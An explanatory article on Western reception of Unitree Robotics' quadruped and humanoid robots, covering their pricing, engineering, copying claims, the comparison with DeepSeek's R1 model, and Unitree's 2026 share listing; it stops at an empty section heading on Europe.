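# How the West received Unitree Robotics, and the comparison with DeepSeek

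## Unitree, its robots and what a "DeepSeek moment" means

Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, makes quadrupeds (four-legged robots, or robot dogs) and humanoids, which have two legs, two arms and a roughly human shape. Wang Xingxing, an engineer, founded it in 2016 at age 26. In 2025 it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, over a quarter of a world market that is still small, according to *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026), a TIME magazine profile. Its shares began trading in Shanghai in August 2026.

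American and European journalists, investors, roboticists and policy commentators described Unitree in three ways in 2024 and 2025. Some saw a maker of cheap hardware that undercut all its competitors, some saw proof that China led in humanoid robots, and others, including members of Congress, saw a security threat.

In early 2025 commentators also began to compare Unitree with DeepSeek, an AI company from the same city whose language model had just shaken American stock markets. How well the comparison fits depends on what Unitree's robots can do and what people mean by a "DeepSeek moment".

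### From a student robot to humanoids

Wang began building quadrupeds in 2013, as a postgraduate at Shanghai University. Most nimble walking robots at the time were large, expensive machines with joints driven by high-pressure hydraulic fluid. Wang chose battery-powered electric motors, which he expected to be cheaper and more agile, as he recalled in KrASIA's *Unitree Robotics develops personal robot dogs that can jog with you*. His master's project, XDog, was a small quadruped with three motors in each leg and force sensors in its feet. It walked at about 0.6 metres per second when IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* featured it in March 2016. Wang told the magazine that Marc Raibert, founder of the American company Boston Dynamics, was his idol, and that the company's papers had helped him design XDog.

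Unitree may owe more than that to Western research. A robotics PhD writing as "KL Divergence", who annotated an interview with Wang for ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*, traces much of the company's hardware and control software to designs published by Western researchers, including Sangbae Kim at MIT and Dan Koditschek at the University of Pennsylvania. On this view, Unitree's achievement was to refine those designs and use Chinese suppliers to make them cheap and reliable. Cheng's *How Unitree became China’s most closely watched robotics IPO*, a more admiring history, credits Wang with an unusual leg design in which all three motors sit near the hip, but it also describes the way the joints are driven as the MIT approach.

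After a few months at the drone maker DJI, Wang set up Unitree. Its first products, the Laikago of 2017 and the AlienGo of 2019, were for research laboratories. The market was tiny. By 2019 Unitree had 27 customers and orders for 33 robots, of which it had delivered eight. But researchers needed little support, because they bought a standard machine and wrote their own software for it. Unitree encouraged this by leaving the low-level controls open. In 2021 the company began selling to consumers as well with the Go1, a robot dog that could jog beside its owner. The Go2 followed in 2023.

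Wang had once told an investor that Unitree would never build a humanoid. He changed his mind after Tesla unveiled its Optimus humanoid in October 2022 and ChatGPT drew the world's attention to AI, but even then he assigned only three full-time employees to the project. Six months later, in August 2023, they had the H1, a 1.8-metre robot that used the joints and motors of Unitree's larger quadrupeds. Cheng describes it as a research platform that could walk and that developers could modify. The smaller G1 followed in 2024, in consumer and research versions. In 2025 Unitree added an entry-level humanoid, the R1, which is unrelated to DeepSeek's language model of the same name. Humanoids brought in 51% of Unitree's revenue that year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which drew on the company's stock market filings.

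### Moving well and working well

In Unitree's best-known videos, its robots dance and turn flips. This takes motion control, the software that keeps a robot balanced and moves its body. Motion control is hard, and Unitree is good at it, partly because of how it builds its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot needs gears that trade speed for force. Two of the motors in the legs of Spot, Boston Dynamics' quadruped, turn 51 times for each turn of the joint. Unitree uses larger motors that turn only 6.33 times. This makes the joint less precise, but it gives way when pushed, and the robot can sense the push through the motor. Understanding AI adds that the simpler joint is also easier to simulate, which makes the robot easier to train.

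The big change came in training. Engineers used to write equations for each movement by hand, and the equations often failed when the surroundings changed. Most robot dogs now learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements, usually in simulation, scores points for staying upright and going where it should, and keeps what works. In April 2024 Wang told the Chinese outlet Titanium Media, in the interview that ChinaTalk later translated, that AI methods had cut the time a humanoid needs to learn to walk from a year or two to a month.

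Walking suits this method well because it depends almost entirely on the robot's body and the ground, which a simulator can imitate, and because a fall is easy to score. A dance adds a sequence of poses that engineers fix in advance, and the robot can perform it without recognising any objects.

Useful work, by contrast, requires generalisation, the ability to do tasks the robot was not prepared for, in places it has not seen. In the same interview, Wang said that some companies had shown videos of robots recognising and picking up plates, but that no data showed the robots would still cope if someone swapped the plate for an apple or a pear. He was talking about other companies' robots, but by August 2026 he was making the same point about the whole industry, including Unitree. At a conference in Beijing he said that AI models succeed almost every time at a task in a fixed setting and far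 less often once the object or the surroundings change, according to the Chinese technology account 极客前线阵地 (2026), in *宇树科技王兴兴谈人形机器人*. In the same speech he conceded that Unitree's robots need retraining for every new task and are less efficient than human workers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*.

Wang also said that the robots' movements can go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres. An error that small hardly matters in a backflip, but it can make a hand drop a cup. A hand must also cope with objects that slip, bend or break. The cheapest G1 has no motors for fingers, since its 23 motors are all in its arms (five each), legs (six each) and torso (one).

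The gap reflects Unitree's research spending, which the company acknowledged in its prospectus had gone mainly to the robot's body and motion control, with relatively little for the AI models that would let a robot handle unfamiliar tasks. It also acknowledged that it had not yet collected training data in real workplaces on a large scale. These admissions deserve some weight because a company about to sell shares has reason to overstate its abilities. Unitree planned to spend half of the 4.2 billion yuan it hoped to raise on these AI models. DeepSeek bought 141 million yuan of Unitree shares in the offering, with a three-year lock-up, and the two companies agreed to cooperate on AI and general-purpose robots, according to *宇树王兴兴联手DeepSeek* by another Chinese technology account, 数码趋势发掘录 (2026).

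The line between moving and working is arguably an artefact of current methods. Wang dislikes the common industry practice of dividing a robot's software into a "cerebrum" that plans and a "cerebellum" that moves. He wants a single model that takes in camera images and controls the joints. If somebody builds a good one, walking and washing up will become the same kind of problem. By his account, nobody had done so by the summer of 2026, and until somebody does, a video of a robot dancing is weak evidence that it can stack shelves.

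A video can mislead even about motion control. The Understanding AI writer who bought a Go2 found that it could balance on its front or hind legs indefinitely but was poor at climbing stairs and following its owner, although Unitree's launch video had shown it doing both.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the week that followed

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which is a language model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. At first few people outside the field noticed. Donald Trump's inauguration the same day overshadowed the release, as eNCA's *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley* recounted. The following weekend DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, close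 to $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company in US history, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

The model startled people partly because it was good. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that it performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. This went against a familiar saying, which Fortune (2025) recalled at the time, that the US innovates and China iterates. Some specialists thought the saying still held. Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, classed DeepSeek's work as fast following in The Irish Times' *The global AI race* (2025). She said a Chinese model that pushed the frontier would change the competition.

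The widely quoted cost of DeepSeek's model, $5.576 million, comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the base model underneath R1. The report counts 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, assumes a rent of $2 an hour, and states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries and the data centres that DeepSeek owns, as Pajot (2025) pointed out in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French institute IFRI. Pajot cited an outside estimate of $1.6 billion for the whole infrastructure. Turning the base model into R1 cost only another $294,000, a figure that DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025 and that Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The saving was real, but many readers in January 2025 mistook the cost of one training run for the full cost of catching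 up, which includes building a company that can do such a run.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for free under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. By September, users of the AI platform Hugging Face had downloaded it 10.9 million times.

All this happened while US chip controls were in force. Since 2022 Washington had barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. The H800 was a weaker version that Nvidia could still sell there until October 2023, when the US government banned it as well. A writer in The Diplomat (2025) argued that R1 showed export controls no longer had a stranglehold on Chinese AI. Huw Roberts disagreed in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He noted that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the ban on them,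 so the tighter rules had barely begun to take effect, and that its founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. Roberts's argument is stronger, because a model trained on chips that were legal when bought is little evidence of how well a later rule works, though it does suggest that the first version of the controls was too loose to work.

### Why "Sputnik moment" did not fit

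On 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and Americans feared that they had fallen behind. Hetzner (2025) explains in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* that the label appealed to investors because share prices rested on the belief that only a handful of very rich American companies could build such models.

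Yasir Atalan rejected the comparison with Sputnik in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He argued that the Soviets built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek trained on American chips and drew on research that both countries share. Sputnik was also a single feat, while AI companies overtake one another in small steps. He still warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a real Sputnik moment unless the US government changed course.

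In the RUSI commentary, Roberts set a stricter test. A real Sputnik moment would require China to surpass American capabilities, and DeepSeek had used techniques that Western companies already knew and could copy with more computing power. Roberts described one slow way China might pass the test, in which its companies would put cheap AI to practical use until Americans noticed that they had backed the wrong strategy. Roberts also listed robotic installations among the fields where China already did better.

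### Two kinds of moment

Pajot proposed that what the Americans were living through was better called a "DeepSeek moment". The phrase has since come to mean a sudden Western realisation that a Chinese firm matches or undercuts the leaders. It has four parts:

- **Low cost:** the firm offers its product, or says it made it, for a fraction of what the leaders spend.
- **Near parity:** the product comes close to the best on measures that people in the field accept.
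- **Surprise:** Western observers did not expect it, or not from China.
- **Doubt about US policy:** people ask whether American restrictions work.

The first two concern the product, while the other two concern the people watching and can come later. DeepSeek had published its base model, with the famous cost figure, in December 2024, a month before the panic. The reaction also depended partly on nationality. Pajot noted that when American researchers built an open reasoning model for less than $50 shortly afterwards, almost nobody cared. That comparison slightly overstates the point, since the $50 paid only for a last round of training on top of an existing model, but the difference in attention was still striking.

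A "ChatGPT moment" is different, though the two phrases often appear in the same articles. It refers to late 2022, when ChatGPT brought language models into mass use, and Wang uses it to mean the point when robots become generally useful. It describes capability, so it would apply equally to an expensive American robot and a cheap Chinese one. A company that sold a humanoid which moved as well as its rivals' for far less money could set off a DeepSeek moment on the strength of its motion control, yet still be years away from the generalisation that a ChatGPT moment requires.

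Wang has described the threshold in several ways. In August 2025, his example was a robot that could follow its owner's instruction to hand a bottle of water to one person in a crowd, in a place it had never been, as Yicai's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025) reported. By November, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025), it was a humanoid that could carry out about 80% of the tasks people gave it, in speech or writing, in an unfamiliar place. A second 80% figure appeared in 2026, which Ning, in *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’*, took to mean success in 80% of unfamiliar settings, and Campbell took to mean a setting that is itself 80% unfamiliar. None of these versions specifies which tasks count, although some, such as fetching water, are much easier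 than others, such as cooking dinner.

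## The $16,000 humanoid: how the press and roboticists received it

Western writers praised Unitree's prices well before the company sold humanoids. When the Go1 robot dog came out in 2021, IEEE Spectrum called it "totally decent looking" and its $2,700 price "astonishingly low". The praise was sincere, but the magazine expected less of the Go1 than it would of a $75,000 robot.

The G1 humanoid got a similar mix of amazement and condescension. Unitree unveiled it in mid-May 2024 at ICRA, a robotics research conference, at a list price of $16,000, compared with $90,000 for the larger H1. heise online's *Humanoid robot Unitree G1 costs 16,000 dollars* (2024) presented it to German readers as the first affordable general-purpose humanoid. TechSpot's *Unitree's $16,000 G1 could become the first mainstream humanoid robot* told readers they could soon own a "fully functional humanoid robot for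 household chores". Popular Science's *Worryingly bendy humanoid robot can crush nuts, slice Coke bottles* was less respectful, describing a "bipedal robot contortionist" and joking that the "nightmare fuel" came free. Later that year, as Unitree prepared for mass production, OODA Loop's news brief *You’ll need to teach this $16,000 humanoid robot how to make breakfast* called the price "both expensive and reasonable".

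The trade press paid more attention to the robot's size. The G1 is 127 cm tall, about the height of an eight-year-old. Oitzman (2024), in *Unitree Robotics unveils G1 humanoid for $16k*, pointed out that it could not reach a typical workbench or work in a normal kitchen. He ruled it out as a replacement for human workers but thought it might suit university laboratories. That guess has proved more accurate than the one about household chores. Two years later, researchers and educators were still the main buyers of Unitree's humanoids, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026), an analysis of the company's share-offering documents.

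The R1 followed on 25 July 2025, at $5,900. TechRadar's *This kickboxing robot is just $6,000 and could be the humanoid breakthrough* had the most excited headline, though its writer noted that the launch video showed none of the voice and image recognition Unitree advertised. Engadget's *This humanoid robot can do cartwheels, handstands and roundhouse kicks* said of the robot's purpose, "your guess is as good as ours". Bloomberg's *Unitree offers a humanoid robot for under US$6,000* (2025) called the R1 a milestone for the industry "if it works as advertised".

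Unitree advertised a fairly modest robot. The standard R1 has fixed fists that cannot grip anything, and its battery lasts about an hour, as Fox News reported. It also needs a person with a remote control. In *Unitree designs R1 humanoid robot to be agile and affordable* (Demaitre, 2025), the company said that autonomy was achievable but that buyers would have to develop it themselves, using the educational version. It was also more cautious than some journalists about household chores, saying that people who expected robots to do them straight away were ahead of the technology.

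### What the price comparisons leave out

The most popular comparison is between Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which starts at $1,600, and Boston Dynamics' Spot, which starts at about $75,000. The Go2 is more than 97% cheaper, but Understanding AI notes that Spot is larger and carries heavier loads. Unitree also makes bigger quadrupeds, including the B2, which seems to start at around $85,000. Prices for both companies' large robots are hard to pin down because each sells several configurations, but at list price, Unitree's robots of similar size to Spot may be no cheaper. Unitree still has a price advantage over at least one American rival, Ghost Robotics, whose rugged Vision 60 quadruped sells for upwards of $165,000.

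Police purchases show what the price difference means to a buyer who only needs a small robot. The Wire China found that the police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree dog and $4,625.50 each for two more. Los Angeles acquired a Boston Dynamics dog in 2023 for $277,918. That is far above Spot's starting price, so it presumably covered much more than a basic robot. A Topeka police spokesman said that companies such as Boston Dynamics had "a much better overall product", but that his department could not afford it.

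Several articles compared the R1's price with a Morgan Stanley estimate that high-end humanoids cost about $200,000 in 2024. This sets the price of a small robot that cannot hold a cup against the cost of the most sophisticated machines in the field. The Decoder gave closer comparisons, listing humanoids from two Chinese companies, EngineAI at $12,000 and UBTech at about $40,000, and HopeJR, an open-source design from the AI company Hugging Face, at $3,000. Tesla's humanoid was not on sale. So in July 2025 Unitree was undercutting its Chinese competitors and its own older models more than it was undercutting any Western product that a customer could order.

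The G1's price depends on the version and the country. In China it started at 99,000 yuan, according to Li and Woo (2025) in *China’s Unitree prices new humanoid robot at deep discount to 2024 model*. That is about $13,800 at the exchange rate they used, below the $16,000 in Western headlines. By 2026 the price for foreign buyers had fallen to $13,500. *Humanoid Robot Price Break* noted that at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2025, Unitree quoted $21,000 for a G1 with five-fingered hands. Xuesu Xiao, a roboticist at George Mason University, paid around $50,000 for the research version.

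Tariffs and shipping also add to the price. The Understanding AI writer paid $4,017, including both, for a Go2 Pro with a list price of $2,800. A few hundred dollars of the difference was because he bought the robot through an eBay seller in Pennsylvania to avoid the paperwork.

Even so, the discount is real. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) recall in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* that hardly anybody could simply order a humanoid in mid-2024. American companies were placing a handful in factories or still working on prototypes. A laboratory that paid $50,000 for a G1 was buying a kind of machine that had barely been on the market before.

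### Why the robots are cheap

Unitree saves money partly by reusing the same parts. The engineering firm Simplexity took a Go2 apart and found the same motor in all twelve joints, three to a leg. Using fewer kinds of parts simplifies assembly and allows larger orders of each. Unitree gave a similar explanation when it launched the G1, telling Oitzman that it had cut the number of wires, chips and screws.

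Unitree also saves money with the 6.33-to-1 gears described earlier. The large motors they need are expensive, but high-ratio gearboxes can cost even more. The strain-wave gear, common in industrial arms, contains a thin metal part that has to flex without breaking. Making one takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment and cutting to within microns. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Unitree's simpler gears can be up to 80% cheaper, and that many factories already own the machines to make them.

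Unitree also makes most of its own components, including motors, gearboxes, laser scanners and depth cameras, and told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that this was its main way of cutting costs. It still buys standard items such as battery cells and the main computing board. Joints account for 50% to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so making them in-house saves the most. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the price of Unitree's motors at 30% to 40% of that of Western equivalents. With suppliers a few hours away by train, the company can also turn a new joint design into a sample within weeks, while a Western firm may need three months or more.

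The lower price comes partly from using less durable parts. Jakub Bartoszek, a motor specialist at the startup MAB Robotics, told Understanding AI that Unitree's motors tend to wear out faster than some other brands'. The design allows for this by making the legs quick to replace. An engineer at Simplexity estimated that an owner could swap one in under a minute.

The Chinese state also helps, with tax credits and large purchases by public institutions. Nobody has a good figure for how much this is worth, but it has probably helped Unitree to grow and so to spread its costs. Still, the company does not appear to be dumping robots below cost. Its gross margin on quadrupeds, the share of the price left after the direct cost of making them, rose from 42% to 55%, according to its filings. For the G1, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate parts at $8,976 and an average selling price of $27,300 before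 tax, a margin of 67%. These margins do not rule out subsidy, because a public university that buys a robot with state money adds to them.

### The price of a simple joint

The cheap gearbox also caused the main complaint about the early G1, that it overheated. When the gears multiply force only a little, the motor must supply most of it, which takes more current. Heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat.

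The first G1s could hold two kilograms at arm's length for a few seconds. With bent arms, they could hold two or three kilograms for two or three minutes, but then needed about half an hour to recover and probably a full hour before they could go back to work. Unitree kept the same kind of joint, but it appears to have reshaped the magnets so that the motors turn more smoothly, packed in more copper wire to lower the resistance, and added a fan near the pelvis in October 2025. By June 2026, a G1 could carry five kilograms with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes, then had to cool down for 5 to 10 minutes. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who report these figures, had no access to long-run wear tests, so the figures reflect the joints' heat limits more than their lifespan.

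The Understanding AI writer's Go2 also had trouble with heat. It walked two miles downhill to his office without difficulty, but on the way back uphill, in 30°C weather, it collapsed within sight of his front door and rolled onto its back, with its battery at 5% and its internal temperature at 84°C. On other days, if he switched it on with its legs slightly out of place, it thrashed until it fell over.

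### Why researchers buy them anyway

Xiao told Understanding AI that ten years ago only a few research groups studied how quadruped robots move, because only they could build one. Then, he said, Unitree "basically democratized the entire world of quadruped locomotion research." His laboratory has four Unitree quadrupeds and one Spot. The Unitrees cost around $15,000 each, far more than the advertised $1,600 but still a fifth of what a Spot costs. Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies AI in robots, told The Wire China that there "just aren't American options that an academic lab could reasonably afford."

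A low price matters more in a laboratory than it might elsewhere, because experiments break robots. Researchers also write their own software, so they do not need a finished product. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the 2026 study of the G1, had surveyed robot dogs the year before in *Quadruped State of The Market*. In it, Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli (2025) judged that Unitree's own software probably did little beyond pre-programmed actions and remote control, and that its tools for connecting a robot to a customer's other systems were "subpar". That would be a serious defect for a power plant that wants its pipes inspected, but a research group can tolerate it. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, for instance, researchers sent a Unitree quadruped into a nearby forest and built a three-dimensional map from the data it collected.

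One of the buyers was Marc Raibert, the Boston Dynamics founder whom Wang had called his idol. In February 2025 Raibert said that his organisation had bought Unitree humanoids and many of its smaller robots for testing and research. The headline of Qian (2025), *Boston Dynamics Buys Robots From China's Unitree to Run Tests, Founder Says*, names Boston Dynamics as the buyer, but the article says it was the AI Institute, which Raibert founded in 2022 to do fundamental research. University laboratories also buy robots for research, so the purchase is less significant than the headline suggests. The article also says that Boston Dynamics wanted to know what its competitor's products could do, which is ordinary curiosity about a rival.

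Nvidia's choice is stronger evidence of Unitree's standing, because Nvidia built a product around a Unitree robot. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a standard humanoid for academic research that uses the body of Unitree's H2 Plus, which is nearly six feet tall. Its first users were to include Stanford, ETH Zurich, the University of California, San Diego, and the research institute Ai2, and Unitree was to sell it from late 2026. Nvidia also promised to support the G1, which it described as widely used by researchers. The new humanoid's hands, however, come from Sharpa, and its onboard computer and AI software come from Nvidia. Most roboticists likewise say that Unitree makes a good body at a good price and leaves the rest to others.

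The robots have fewer uses outside research. Elad Inbar, whose Texas company RobotLab distributes them, said most customers buy them for research because "there is no set use case." Unitree says its non-academic customers mostly buy the robots to attract people to shops, tourist sites and exhibitions. KL Divergence, the annotator at ChinaTalk, considered the humanoids "not particularly advanced or capable". Robot dogs have some steadier uses in inspecting power grids, subway tunnels and gas pipelines.

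Knuhtsen and colleagues think the dismissals of the G1 are out of date. They estimate that up to 250 Unitree humanoids went into industrial trials or regular work in 2025, mostly carrying light boxes, and they found one company with 30 of them. But 250 is less than 5% of the humanoids Unitree shipped that year, and people steered most of the 250 remotely. A remotely steered robot can be worth paying for if it costs less than an on-site worker. Its use shows that the joints are getting better, but provides little evidence about whether the robot could do the job alone.

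### The charge of copying

On 18 August 2026, the day before Unitree's shares began trading, the Reuters reporter Martina traced the company's most successful robot dogs to research funded by the US military. Between 2010 and 2020 the Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, among them Gavin Kenneally, removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the legs, which made a robot better at sensing the ground. In 2019 an MIT laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a small, strong quadruped that could do backflips. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, had published the details of its joints in his master's thesis some months earlier. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies online.

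Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who worked at the same laboratory, also said that Unitree had copied the robot's shape, structure and design. Unitree says on its website that it "independently developed" its motors, gearboxes and controllers. Both accounts could be true, since a company can develop its own parts and still copy another robot's overall design.

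Unitree cannot have taken the whole idea from Mini Cheetah, because it was selling an electric quadruped in 2017, two years before that robot appeared. Wang did know the earlier work, though. His 2016 thesis cited an Army-funded paper by Kenneally and the MIT laboratory, whose contributions he called "pioneering". Katz and Ramos describe closer imitation in the Go series, which began in 2021. None of this was theft, because the researchers had published their results for others to use. No researcher Martina interviewed wanted such work kept secret.

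Ramos gave Unitree full credit for the "proper engineering" that then turned a laboratory robot into one a factory could make by the thousand. KL Divergence had written in ChinaTalk that "they productized the research." Both saw manufacturing as an achievement in its own right, and the American record supports them. Katz had the design first but decided not to produce his joints because he thought there would be no market. Kenneally started a company, Ghost Robotics, which has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly to military and government customers. Unitree sold 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025 alone. In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from buy-American rules to buy two Go2s, on the grounds that American companies did not make enough alternatives "of a satisfactory quality".

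Kenneally blames the gap on an unequal contest between private American companies and a coordinated Chinese national strategy. That is a fair description of the past few years, and Ghost Robotics still struggles to find magnets that do not come from China. It explains less about Unitree's first years, when the market was as small as Katz had feared and the company entered it anyway. Katz sees some good in the outcome. He told Martina that robotics "has advanced a lot because of the availability of actuators", the motorised joints he had chosen not to sell.

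## The DeepSeek comparison of 2025: analysts, investors and Europe

On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, sixteen of Unitree's H1 humanoids danced beside human performers at the Spring Festival Gala, a Lunar New Year show on Chinese state television with more than a billion viewers. Unitree became famous overnight, according to Fortune (2026). On 17 February Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies in Beijing, and Wang sat in the front row with the founder of Huawei and the chairman of the electric-car maker BYD.

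By then the English-language press was pairing the two Hangzhou companies. The Star's *Battle of the bots* (2025), an article from the South China Morning Post, credited "recent successes from DeepSeek and Unitree" with fuelling China's bid to lead in humanoid robots. Dao Insights asked whether Unitree was the next DeepSeek. Its article dated the gala to 29 February, which is an error because 2025 was not a leap year.

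Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese industrial policy then at Princeton University, made the comparison most directly. In March he told the Washington Post that Unitree was almost a symbol of China's ability to work at the cutting edge of robotics, and that it had become "kind of like the DeepSeek of the robotics world for China". The second remark appears in OODA Loop's *China wants to lead the world in robots*, which reproduces the opening of the Post's article. Given the first remark, Chan was talking about what the company stood for rather than claiming that its robots were as intelligent as anyone else's.

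He did not call it a "DeepSeek moment" either. In *Embodied AI*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) use that phrase for the release of R1 itself. They describe a more direct link between DeepSeek and robots. In their view, R1 probably helped persuade China's leaders that the country's AI was mature enough to move into factories and other physical work. In March 2025 the government's annual work report listed "embodied AI", meaning AI that senses and acts through a machine, among the industries of the future. That same month, humanoids from Unitree's rival UBTech were working together in a Zeekr car factory, using a model based on R1.

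### The argument that China leads

SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, published in March 2025, was an alarmed "Call for Action" addressed to the United States. It argued that robots will soon build other robots, so whoever makes the most robots will get cheaper and better ones and pull further ahead. It said only China was in a position to do this, which made China's lead an "existential threat" to the US. Its best evidence was its estimate that an identical robot arm cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the US as in China, and its claim that even parts labelled as American relied on Chinese materials.

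Its two claims about Unitree have held up less well. It called the G1 "the only viable humanoid robot on the market" and "entirely decoupled from American components". Fifteen months later, Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the same firm, conceded that the original G1 was not very capable when it shipped. According to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by the German think tank MERICS, which studies China, Unitree also trains its robots with Nvidia's simulation software and was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest onboard computer. SemiAnalysis sells its research by subscription, and Niko Ciminelli, a co-author of the Knuhtsen study, is also a venture investor, as ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* notes.

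Other authors had commercial interests too. Casado and Neuberger (2025) wrote in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* that China was "running away with the hard power part of AI". They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had called R1 a Sputnik moment. Within two weeks, Xu and Zhang (2025) wrote in *The Chinese robots are coming*, published in the Washington Post, that China was "miles ahead". The Post disclosed that both work for Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who invests in robotics.

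Xu and Zhang's most striking figure was that Chinese factories installed nearly 300,000 robots in 2024, against 34,000 in the US. The figure shows that China is automating quickly, but it is weak evidence about humanoids, because most factory robots are fixed machines that repeat one task. Xu and Zhang also acknowledged that the US was ahead in software, advanced chips and basic research, which matter a great deal in making humanoids useful.

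The Carnegie report was more careful. It credits China with cheap manufacturing and a wide range of factories where it can test robots, but also lists weaknesses in AI chips and force sensors. In January 2026 Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi turned their report's argument into a Washington Post opinion piece, *DeepSeek was a warning shot. China is building its next surprise*. They pointed out that Chinese AI labs had been catching up in plain sight throughout 2024 while Western observers paid too little attention. China was now pursuing robots just as openly, they wrote, so Americans should expect another shock.

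This is a good reason to watch Chinese robotics but a weaker basis for prediction. The language models had been gaining on their American rivals in standard tests. For robots, the article mostly cites government plans, local funding and manufacturing strength, though it describes the technology as "not yet commercially viable or widely deployed".

China's lead is clearest in production. MERICS counts 12,800 humanoids made there in 2025, about 90% of the world total. Unitree's 5,500 would be nearly two-fifths of the world total, more than the "over a quarter" that Campbell reported, so the counts differ. On either figure Unitree was a very large maker of humanoids, but humanoids were rare compared with industrial robots, of which China makes 556,000 a year, according to MERICS.

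Most of Unitree's humanoids went to researchers, educators and people who wanted to draw a crowd. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that Nvidia, Apple and Meta have all bought hundreds of G1s. Some of the most advanced American companies therefore do their robot research on Chinese machines. This is a kind of leadership, but these customers buy the robots for research because the robots cannot yet do the work they are meant for.

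### Forecasts and the stock market

Banks reached similar conclusions by looking at the supply chain. Ming Hsun Lee of Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the components for Tesla's Optimus would cost $50,000 to $60,000 if the major parts came from outside China, according to Gulf Today (2025). He expected the world to buy a million humanoids a year by 2030, about 70 times as many as it made in 2025. Citi projected 648 million humanoids by 2050, a figure Xu and Zhang cite.

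*Learning How to Say "Robot" in Chinese* (Bellard, 2025) reports that Morgan Stanley counted 5,688 Chinese patents containing the word "humanoid" over five years, against 1,483 American ones. This count is a poor measure of how good the inventions are. The bank's better argument was that China has established suppliers, local customers and state support. All of this helps predict who will make humanoids if people want them, but it does not show that people will want a million a year.

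Funds that hold Chinese robot shares rose between 1% and 6% in the days after Xi's symposium, according to Dao Insights. By November 2025 the state planning agency had warned of a bubble. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called the warning a rare official expression of concern. China had more than 140 humanoid makers that year. Chibo Tang of the venture capital firm Gobi Partners told Fortune (2026) that uses for the robots were "still so limited" that the companies could not really begin mass production.

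None of this held back Unitree's listing on 19 August 2026. The issue price of 150.80 yuan valued the company at about 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion. The shares touched 1,100 yuan when trading opened and ended the day up 460%, valuing the company at about $50 billion. The next day they fell 18.7%, and after a week they stood at 591.53 yuan. *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) put that price at about 877 times annual earnings, compared with an industry average of 39.

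Unitree's growth was already slowing. First-quarter revenue rose 68% to 423 million yuan, after growing 333% the year before, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026). Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said in the same article that the real boom might come next year or in a decade, because humanoids struggle to beat industrial robots in factories and robot vacuum cleaners in homes. Chinese officials and advisers were often less certain about humanoids than the American writers who presented China as the leader.

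Unitree's third-quarter profit fell by more than 17% while its research spending rose 250%, according to Yicai's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). The extra money went towards embodied AI, the part of the robot the company had neglected. The shares remained volatile. They briefly touched 809 yuan on 10 November, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026), and fell more than 10% in morning trading a week later, according to 每日经济新闻's *人形机器人概念震荡下挫 宇树科技跌超10%* (2026). They were still worth several times the issue price.

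DeepSeek, one of the shareholders, paid 141 million yuan at the issue price for about 0.2% of Unitree, too little to give it any control. It bought the shares more than a year after commentators began comparing the two companies.

### Europe as customer, supplier and rival

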